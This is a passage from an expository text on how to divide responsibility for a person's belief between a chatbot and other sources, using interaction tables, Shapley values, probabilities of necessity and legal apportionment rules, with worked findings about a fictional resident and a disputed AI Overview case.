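Hearing the claim from both the chatbot and the neighbour raises belief from 10 to 80 per cent, a rise of 70 points. Without the chatbot, 25 per cent of the same people would have believed it, a drop of 55 points. Without the neighbour, 20 per cent would have believed it, a drop of 60 points. These drops are 79 and 86 per cent of the rise, which add up to more than 100 per cent, so they cannot both be shares of it.

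The losses add up to 115 points, 45 more than the whole rise, and *interaction* accounts for the excess. Alone, the chatbot raises belief by 10 points and the neighbour by 15. Together they raise it by 70 rather than 25, so 45 points appear only when people hear the claim from both. Removing the chatbot loses its own 10 points and the 45, and removing the neighbour loses the neighbour's 15 and the same 45, so adding the two losses counts those 45 points twice.

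This could happen because people dismiss a lone chatbot as unreliable and a lone neighbour as a gossip, but believe the claim when the two seem to confirm each other. The 45 points then depend on both sources together. Formulas such as Shapley values can divide the points between them, but only by adding a rule that is not in the table.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer: 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink and 12 among those who do both. In the last group, smoking accounts for 75 per cent of the cases and alcohol for 67 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some cases needed both.

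Rothman and Greenland also describe a mistake that would be easy to repeat with AI. In the 1970s, government scientists proposed that exposures at work cause as much as 40 per cent of cancer. Critics answered that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cases. Rothman and Greenland call this argument fallacious because one case can have several causes, so there is no upper limit on the sum of the percentages. By the same reasoning, if a survey showed that neighbours were necessary for 86 per cent of a rise in belief, the chatbot could still have been necessary for more than 14 per cent.

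The table does not determine how many people needed both sources. Suppose that hearing the claim never puts anyone off. Of every 100 people, the chatbot alone would convince 10, the neighbour alone would convince 15, and the two together would convince 70. If these 10 and 15 are different people, one source is enough for 25 people and 45 need both. If the 10 are all among the 15, one source is enough for only 15 people and 55 need both. The percentages in the table are the same in both cases.

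### Two sources that replace each other

In the next invented table, one source is as effective as two.

| | Not from a neighbour | From a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| **Not from a chatbot** | 10% | 80% |
| **From a chatbot** | 80% | 80% |

Removing the chatbot changes nothing, because 80 per cent still believe the claim after hearing it from the neighbour. Removing the neighbour changes nothing either. Removing both lowers belief by 70 points, to 10 per cent. This is overdetermination in a group, and the interaction is negative because each source alone raises belief by 70 points, so adding the two effects would predict a rise of 140 points, 70 more than the actual rise.

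As with Ana's newspaper, the result depends on the comparison. The chatbot's effect is 70 points compared with hearing nothing and zero compared with hearing the claim from a neighbour, so the two zeros don't mean that neither source influenced anyone.

### What shares require

Dividing a change in belief between two sources gives a definite answer under these conditions:

- The investigator has specified what would replace each source, such as silence or a rebuttal.
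- Each source has the same effect whether or not the other is present. This is *additivity*.
- Removing one source leaves the other as it was.
- Both sources push in the same direction.

If the bottom right-hand figure in the first table were 35 per cent instead of 80, the chatbot would add 10 points and the neighbour 15, whichever came first. The chatbot would then account for 40 per cent of the total rise of 25 points, and the neighbour for 60 per cent.

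The last condition matters because the effects of opposing causes can add up exactly and still not divide into sensible shares. Mill describes a reservoir with a stream running in and a drain running out. Each has its full effect, even if the water level never changes. Suppose the chatbot raises Ana's confidence by 30 points and Marta's doubts lower it by 10. The net rise is 20 points, so the chatbot's share would be 150 per cent and Marta's would be minus 50 per cent.

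Beliefs about public questions often seem to fail these conditions. People use one source to judge another, which breaks additivity. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI system changed people's minds more if they already trusted AI, so whatever had built that trust may have interacted with the conversation. The sources may also affect each other. If Marta got the forecast from the same chatbot, removing the chatbot would remove her remark too. If Ana repeats Marta's remark to the chatbot, the chatbot's answer may change.

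Whether influences add up also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose Ana is 50 per cent sure that a forecast is right. She judges that the chatbot's answer is four times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong, and that Marta's remark is twice as likely. If the two are independent evidence and Ana updates by Bayes' rule, she is 80 per cent sure after hearing the chatbot and 89 per cent sure after then hearing Marta. In the other order, she goes to 67 per cent and then to 89. The chatbot therefore adds 30 percentage points if it comes first but 22 if it comes second.

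On the scale of odds, the order of the sources makes no difference. Ana goes from 1:1 to 8:1, which is three doublings, and the chatbot's answer supplies two of them, so it makes sense to say it supplied two-thirds of her new evidence. This is probably the best case for assigning a source a share of one person's belief, but it works only if she weighs evidence like a statistician and the sources are independent.

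Changing the scale would not remove the interaction in the first table. If the percentages were one person's confidence, independent evidence from the two sources would raise that confidence from 10 per cent to only 43 per cent, not 80.

Group figures can add up perfectly even when the sources did not work separately on each person. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, describe a group of two people. Put in terms of belief, either source alone would convince the first person, while the second needs both. Each source alone convinces half the group and the two together convince all of it, so the effects seem to add up. But the sources are redundant for the first person and work only together for the second, and these two effects cancel out in the average.

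An investigator can test additivity for a group by measuring belief in all four situations. Experiments that only compare people who talked to a chatbot with people who did not can measure the chatbot's average effect, but not how that effect depends on what the neighbours said.

### What a percentage can measure

Even an accurate percentage may not measure what people had in mind. "The chatbot accounts for 40 per cent" could refer to one person's belief, differences between people's beliefs, or the parts of a claim.

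For *one person's belief*, influence is often all or nothing. If Ana would not have believed the forecast without the chatbot, the chatbot made all the difference, and the same can be true of Marta. Northcott notes that this happens whenever we describe causes only as necessary or sufficient, and that describing partial influence requires probabilities. If Ana resembles the people in the first table, the chatbot raised her probability of believing the forecast from 25 to 80 per cent, given that she also heard it from Marta. That increase is the difference the chatbot made, but it is not a share of her belief.

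A *share of the variation in a population* is about why some people believe a claim and others do not. The usual method, analysis of variance, calculates how far each group's average outcome departs from the overall average, then divides the squared departures into a part for each cause and a part for their interaction. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with another one, because a difference from the average is not the outcome itself. The result also depends on who is in the population.

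The first table shows how strong that dependence can be. Suppose the same percentages hold in three towns, where people differ only in how they hear the claim. The last three columns divide the variation that the two sources explain.

| How people hear the claim | Chatbot | Neighbour | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from a neighbour, half also from a chatbot | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All from a chatbot, half also from a neighbour | 0% | 100% | 0% |
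| Half from a chatbot and, independently, half from a neighbour | 36% | 47% | 17% |

In the first town, everyone has heard the claim from a neighbour, so neighbours cannot explain why some people believe it and others don't. Neighbours are still a cause of most of the belief, since far fewer people would believe the claim without them. Rothman and Greenland give a similar example from farming. Certain fowl develop yellow shanks only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains would call the trait genetic, while a farmer who feeds different kinds of corn to one susceptible strain would call it environmental.

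Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, defend a limited use of such percentages. If the effects add up and the causes are independent of each other, a cause's percentage is how much the variance would fall if that cause were the same for everyone. In their example, genes account for 60 per cent of the variance in plant height, and making all the plants genetically alike would reduce the variance by 60 per cent, whichever genotype they shared.

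That prediction fails when influences interact. In the third town, the chatbot accounts for 36 per cent of the explained variation. If nobody used it, belief would be at 10 per cent in one half of the town and 25 per cent in the other, and this variation would fall by 92 per cent. If everybody used it, the two halves would be at 20 and 80 per cent, and the variation would rise by about a fifth. Lewontin made the same point about genes and environments, that removing a source of variation can increase the total.

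A *share of a claim's separable parts* is the proportion of those parts that a contributor originated. If a leaflet makes ten claims and a chatbot originated three of them, the chatbot supplied 30 per cent of the claims. This calculation needs no assumption about how the claims persuade anyone, which is why the Navier–Stokes proof can be broken into elements even though the contributors depended on each other. The result does depend on how finely the text is divided. It is also a poor guide to influence, since Ana may find nine of the claims boring and come to oppose the charge because of the tenth.

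### Shares as a convention

Some decisions require shares that add up to 100 per cent, whether or not the causes can be divided that way. If a chatbot company and a newspaper must together compensate Ana for the loss of her shop, somebody has to decide how much each will pay. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld considers whether courts could apportion responsibility for harm by comparing causes, given that "A was a more important cause than B" has several meanings. A court could also adopt a fixed rule, such as equal payments, without claiming to know how much each cause contributed.

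Public health offers a precedent. Frakt, Jha and Glied (2020), in *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions*, discuss a ranking of US counties that gives 40 per cent of the weight to social and economic factors, 30 to health behaviours, 20 to clinical care and 10 to the physical environment. Its creators acknowledge that no set of weights is correct. Frakt et al. accept such weights for rankings if the people using them are open about the value judgements behind them.

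Another option is to give the combination its own share. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes weights for different combinations of causes, and the weights add up to exactly 100 per cent. For the first table, if nobody would have accepted the claim from either source alone, a similar approach could assign 14 per cent of the rise to the chatbot alone, 21 per cent to the neighbour alone and 64 per cent to the two together (figures rounded). This is more informative than adding the interaction to one of the other shares, although it doesn't give a single figure for the chatbot.

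The case against shares is that people mistake them for predictions of what removing a cause would do. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* criticises the practice of assigning each unit of lost health to a single cause. This practice arose from the need to record one cause of death for each patient, but it creates the illusion that the causes are independent and that removing one would remove exactly the loss assigned to it. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* warns that people also misuse such proportions to rank preventable causes, although the proportions do not show how preventable anything is.

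Published shares can also differ widely. Frakt and colleagues list four studies that attribute between 29 and 49 per cent of health to behaviour and between 10 and 20 per cent to medical care. Other research attributes 40 to 50 per cent of the gain in life expectancy since the middle of the twentieth century to health care. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because some are about differences between people and others about changes over time, but a reader cannot tell which are which from the percentages alone.

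The mistake could be just as serious with beliefs. If a report scaled down the losses of 55 and 60 points in the first table so that they added up to 70, the chatbot would get about 33 points. A regulator might then expect that if the chatbot were stopped from repeating the claim, belief among people who hear it from both sources would fall from 80 to 47 per cent. It would actually fall to 25 per cent. In the redundant case, an equal split would give the chatbot 35 points, but stopping it would not reduce belief at all.

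## Calculating shares and reporting a finding

Several formulas can divide a rise in belief between two sources even when the sources interact, but they give different answers. The two invented tables from the discussion of additivity can be used to compare them. In the first table, 10 per cent of people believe a claim if they hear it from neither source, 20 per cent if they hear it only from a chatbot, 25 per cent if they hear it only from a neighbour, and 80 per cent if they hear it from both. In the second, the redundant table, the figures are 10, 80, 80 and 80.

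### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing what a group achieves together. It lets the members arrive one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages the result over every possible order. For the first table, this gives the following percentage points:

| Order of arrival | Chatbot adds | Neighbour adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot first | 10 | 60 |
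| Neighbour first | 55 | 15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 32.5 | 37.5 |

In the redundant table, whichever source arrives first adds 70 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 35. In both tables, the values add up to the full 70-point rise. With two sources, each gets its separate effect plus half the interaction. The chatbot's 32.5 points in the first table are therefore its own 10 plus half of 45.

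The orders are imaginary, so the result is the same whether people actually heard the chatbot or the neighbour first. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) apply the rule to legal cases in which people escape liability too easily under the but-for test. In one case, three people lean on a parked car and it rolls off a mountain, though any two of them would have been enough to move it. None of them is a but-for cause, but each has a Shapley value of one-third. In another case, a fish pond becomes lethal at 75 units of a chemical. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each. Only the first firm is a but-for cause, but the Shapley value assigns it two-thirds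 of the damage and each of the others one-sixth.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Ferey and Dehez interpret as legal principles:

- The shares cover the whole damage and no more.
- Anyone who never adds to the damage pays nothing.
- People who always add the same amount pay the same amount.
- If a case involves two separate harms, dividing them separately gives the same totals as dividing them together.

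The last condition, which mathematicians call additivity, is about adding harms together. It does not require the sources' effects to add up, which is what additivity meant in the discussion of the two tables. Mathematicians have proved that only one rule meets all four conditions, but the claim that a division should meet them is a view about fairness.

### Attributable fraction and probability of necessity

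The *attributable fraction* compares people who had an exposure with similar people who did not. In the first table, 80 per cent of those who heard both sources believe the claim, compared with 25 per cent of those who heard only the neighbour. The chatbot's attributable fraction is (80 − 25)/80, or about 69 per cent. The neighbour's is (80 − 20)/80, or 75 per cent. The two add up to 144 per cent, so they cannot be shares. In the redundant table, both fractions are zero.

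People often interpret this number as the *probability of necessity*, the probability that someone who was exposed and believes the claim would not have believed it without the exposure. Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that the number equals this probability under two assumptions.

The first assumption is that there is no confounding. Suppose chatbot users were already more inclined to believe the claim, so that 45 per cent of them, rather than 25 per cent, would have believed it from the neighbour alone. Then only 35 of every 80 believers would have needed the chatbot, so the share would be 44 per cent rather than 69 per cent.

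The second assumption is that the exposure never prevents anyone from believing. It failed in the earlier example of 1,000 residents who took the retailers' forecast from a chatbot. Of these, 200 would not have believed the forecast without it, but using the chatbot led 50 other people to miss an article that would have convinced them. The probability of necessity is therefore 200/1,000, or 20 per cent, while the attributable fraction is 150/1,000, or 15 per cent.

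If the first assumption holds but the second fails, the attributable fraction is only a lower bound on the chatbot's probability of necessity. By Tian and Pearl's formulas, that probability is then between 69 and 94 per cent in the first table and between 0 and 25 per cent in the redundant one. In the redundant case, it would be 25 per cent if, of every 100 people, the chatbot convinced 20 whom the neighbour could not and put off 20 whom the neighbour would have convinced.

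The gap can be much wider. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an example that we can restate in terms of belief. A chatbot raises belief in a claim from 10 to 40 per cent among moderates and lowers it from 80 to 10 per cent among an equal number of hardliners. Overall, belief falls from 45 to 25 per cent, so an investigator who looked only at the average would conclude that the chatbot had convinced nobody. Yet at least 60 per cent of the people who believe the claim after using the chatbot would not have believed it otherwise.

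Some American courts ask whether an exposure at least doubled the risk of an injury, because without confounding, a doubled risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least 50 per cent. The chatbot meets that threshold in the first table, where it makes belief 3.2 times as likely, but not in the redundant one.

Tian and Pearl also define a *probability of sufficiency*, the probability that exposure would have convinced someone who was not exposed and does not believe. In the first table, 75 of every 100 people who heard only the neighbour reject the claim. Under the same assumptions, the chatbot would have convinced 55 of those 75, or 73 per cent. This number is useful for planning a campaign, but it does not help explain a belief that already exists.

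All these calculations treat belief as yes-or-no. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the probability of necessity to outcomes with several ordered levels, which for belief could be "doubtful", "inclined to believe" and "certain".

### Degree of responsibility

For a single event whose circumstances are fully known, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a cause's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0.

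If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive. Each voter therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive and has degree 1. These six degrees add up to 6 rather than 1, so they are not shares of the victory.

Ana heard the forecast from both the chatbot and Marta, and either alone would have convinced her. Her belief depends on the chatbot's answer only if Marta's remark is removed, so *k* is 1 and the answer has degree 1/2. If Ana had needed to hear the forecast from both, the answer and the remark would each have degree 1.

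The degree in the newspaper case depends on which imagined situations the investigator allows. If we can keep fixed the fact that Ana did not take the forecast from the newspaper, the chatbot's answer has degree 1. But Chockler and Halpern also consider excluding unreasonable situations. That arguably rules out the situation in which the chatbot says nothing, the newspaper prints the forecast, and Ana still misses it. If we exclude it, we have to remove the newspaper's forecast as well, and the degree falls to 1/2.

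Their *degree of blame* depends on what a person knew before acting. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and none knows which of them has the only live bullet, the one who has it bears responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10. Similarly, a company whose tests had shown that its chatbot often invents lawsuits would have a higher degree of blame for a false answer than a company with no reason to expect one. Neither number accounts for intentions or for what else the person could have done, so it cannot determine moral responsibility on its own.

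### A framework for two causes

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, set out to divide responsibility between two causes, such as smoking and asbestos exposure in a worker who developed lung cancer. They sort people into types by whether they would have had the outcome with both causes, with each one alone and with neither. They then decide how to divide responsibility for each type and average those shares over everyone who had both exposures and the outcome.

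Under their main rule, a cause that acted alone gets full responsibility, and two causes that both played a part get half each. The next table applies this rule to the numbers in the first table on belief. Of every 100 people who hear both sources, 80 believe the claim. As before, the number who needed both sources is unknown, so the table gives the two extremes.

| Type of believer | If no one is of the "either" type | If as many as possible are | Chatbot's part | Neighbour's part |
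|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would believe it anyway | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs the chatbot only | 10 | 0 | All | 0 |
| Needs the neighbour only | 15 | 5 | 0 | All |
| Either source is enough | 0 | 10 | Half | Half |
| Needs both sources | 45 | 55 | Half | Half |

The chatbot's total is 32.5 believers in both columns, and the neighbour's is 37.5. The unknown number cancels out, so the four percentages are enough:

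chatbot's responsibility = (both + chatbot only − neighbour only − neither) / (2 × both)

This gives the chatbot a share of (80 + 20 − 25 − 10)/160, or 40.6 per cent, and the neighbour 46.9 per cent. The remaining 12.5 per cent represents people who would have believed the claim anyway. In the redundant table, each source gets 43.75 per cent and the remainder is again 12.5 per cent.

These are the Shapley values divided by 80, the percentage who believe, instead of by the rise of 70. Epidemiologists have a related method, the "average attributable fraction", which removes risk factors in every possible order and averages the results. *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* (Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke, 2009) compares it with other methods.

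We can also use the types to average the degree of responsibility over the 80 believers. In the first table, the average is between 69 and 75 per cent for the chatbot and between 75 and 81 per cent for the neighbour, depending on the column. In the redundant table, it is 43.75 per cent for each of them.

To use the framework for beliefs, researchers would need data that meet several conditions:

- They know whether each person heard each source and whether the person believes the claim, as yes-or-no answers.
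- Neither source affects the other. If Marta got the forecast from the chatbot, the framework does not apply.
- The four groups are comparable, ideally because the researchers assigned people to them at random.
- Hearing a source never puts anyone off the claim.

Data can disprove the last condition but cannot prove it. For instance, finding that fewer people believe the claim after hearing both sources than after hearing one would disprove it. The condition is especially doubtful in politics, where some people seem to harden their views when a chatbot disagrees with them.

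The experiment would also need to be fairly large. With 400 people in each of the four groups, the chatbot's 40.6 per cent would have a margin of error of about four points, and the difference between the chatbot and the neighbour could easily be due to chance.

Even a perfect experiment would not reveal which type Ana is. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* that an interaction is hard to identify after the event, even with randomised trials. They propose using a second outcome that may appear later. For a belief, that might be whether the person signs a petition.

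### What the choice of formula decides

In the lung cancer data that Luo and colleagues use, the equal-split rule assigns 51.8 per cent of the responsibility to smoking and 45.6 per cent to asbestos. They also try a rule that gives asbestos a larger share, for cases where an employer's negligence seems more blameworthy than smoking. Under that rule, asbestos gets between 56.2 and 57.4 per cent, although the cancer rates are the same. If we treat the chatbot company like the employer, its share in the first table rises from 40.6 per cent to between 51 and 53 per cent, without any change in what anyone believes or why.

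The Shapley value allows similar adjustments. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that a weighted version matches the two steps in an influential American guide to injury law, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Suppose the chatbot company gets twice the neighbour's weight. In the first table, it takes two-thirds of the 45-point interaction, so the chatbot's value rises to 40 points and the neighbour's falls to 30. In the redundant table, the same weights reduce the chatbot's value from 35 points to about 23, even if they were meant to penalise the company, because the interaction there is an overlap that the rule subtracts.

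The formulas also answer different questions, even before anyone adjusts them.

| Formula | First table (chatbot, neighbour) | Redundant table (each source) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 32.5 and 37.5 points | 35 points | How can we divide the rise if order should not matter? |
| Probability of necessity | 69% and 75% | 0% | How many believers would not believe without this source? |
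| Degree of responsibility, averaged | 69–75% and 75–81% | 43.75% | How close did the belief come to depending on this source? |
| Luo framework, equal split | 40.6% and 46.9% | 43.75% | How can we divide responsibility for beliefs people already hold? |

Of the four, only the probability of necessity helps predict what would happen if the chatbot stopped repeating the claim. A court dividing a bill between two defendants needs shares that add up to the whole bill, so the Shapley value suits it better. *How to share joint liability* points out that a court can divide damages by causation or by degree of misconduct, and the two methods may give different shares.

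Courts sometimes decline to divide responsibility. Luo and colleagues describe *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, a British case from 2011, in which asbestos exposure at work had raised a person's risk of mesothelioma by only about 18 per cent. The formula above guarantees only that the probability of necessity was at least about 15 per cent. The UK Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to the exposure at work because it had "materially increased the risk". Online advertisers often use an even simpler rule, which credits a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked.

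### Writing a finding

A finding about where a belief came from should be specific enough for someone else to check. It should state:

- the claim, as a full sentence
- who holds the belief, and since when
- what kind of contribution the AI system made
- which notion of cause the investigator used
- what would have happened instead, in the comparison the investigator chose
- the evidence, including what it leaves open
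- a share with its formula, or the reason for not giving one

For Ana, in the version where she hears the forecast from both the chatbot and Marta, it could read as follows. (The email is an added detail.)

> Since Monday evening, Ana has believed that the congestion charge will empty the high street. The forecast came from the retailers' association. The chatbot selected it from six published positions, and Marta repeated it the same evening. Under the NESS test, the chatbot's answer was a cause of Ana's belief. It was not a but-for cause when compared with no answer, because Marta's remark would have convinced her anyway. The chat log records the answer, and an email from the previous week shows that Ana had no opinion then. Only Ana's account supports the statements about Marta. Neither the chatbot nor Marta is assigned a share, because either would have been enough to convince Ana.

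The second finding is about the customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract with Wolf River Electric.

By 5 March 2025, the customer gave some credence to the claim that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River. The evidence in the company's complaint indicates that Google's AI Overview originated this claim by merging reports about other companies. If the customer read it there or heard it from someone who had, the belief traces to the Overview by transmission. The Overview was probably also a but-for cause, meaning that the customer would not have formed the belief if shown only the four pages the Overview cited. The customer's search history could confirm how the claim reached them, and a search of the model's training text could reveal an earlier statement of it. Google disputes Wolf River's account, and no court has ruled on it. There is no share to calculate because the evidence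 identifies no second source of the claim.

The customer's trust in Google and decision to search were also causes, so the second finding does not mean that the Overview was "100 per cent responsible".

### Common errors

Some mistakes come from the calculations and others from the way people report them.

- **Applying a group's figure to one person without checking that the person is typical.** *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean court decision about smoking, makes this a condition for using such figures. If Ana distrusts chatbots more than the people in an experiment did, their 69 per cent does not apply to her.
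- **Treating a small effect as proof that the system was not a cause.** The same comment warns against this, since the usual formula gives only a lower bound.
- **Ignoring when people came to believe the claim.** *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts also count an exposure as a cause if the injury would otherwise have happened later. If a chatbot convinces 100 people on Monday whom a newspaper would have convinced on Tuesday, a survey on Wednesday gives an attributable fraction of zero. A survey on Monday night could give 100 per cent.
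- **Confusing a share with a kind of contribution.** "The belief is 41 per cent AI-generated" suggests that the system made up part of the claim. The same 41 per cent could describe a chatbot that repeated a leaflet word for word.
- **Choosing the formula after seeing the results.** In the redundant table, a company could report a probability of necessity of zero while its critics reported a responsibility of 43.75 per cent. Both would have calculated correctly, so an investigator should choose the question and the formula before looking at the data.
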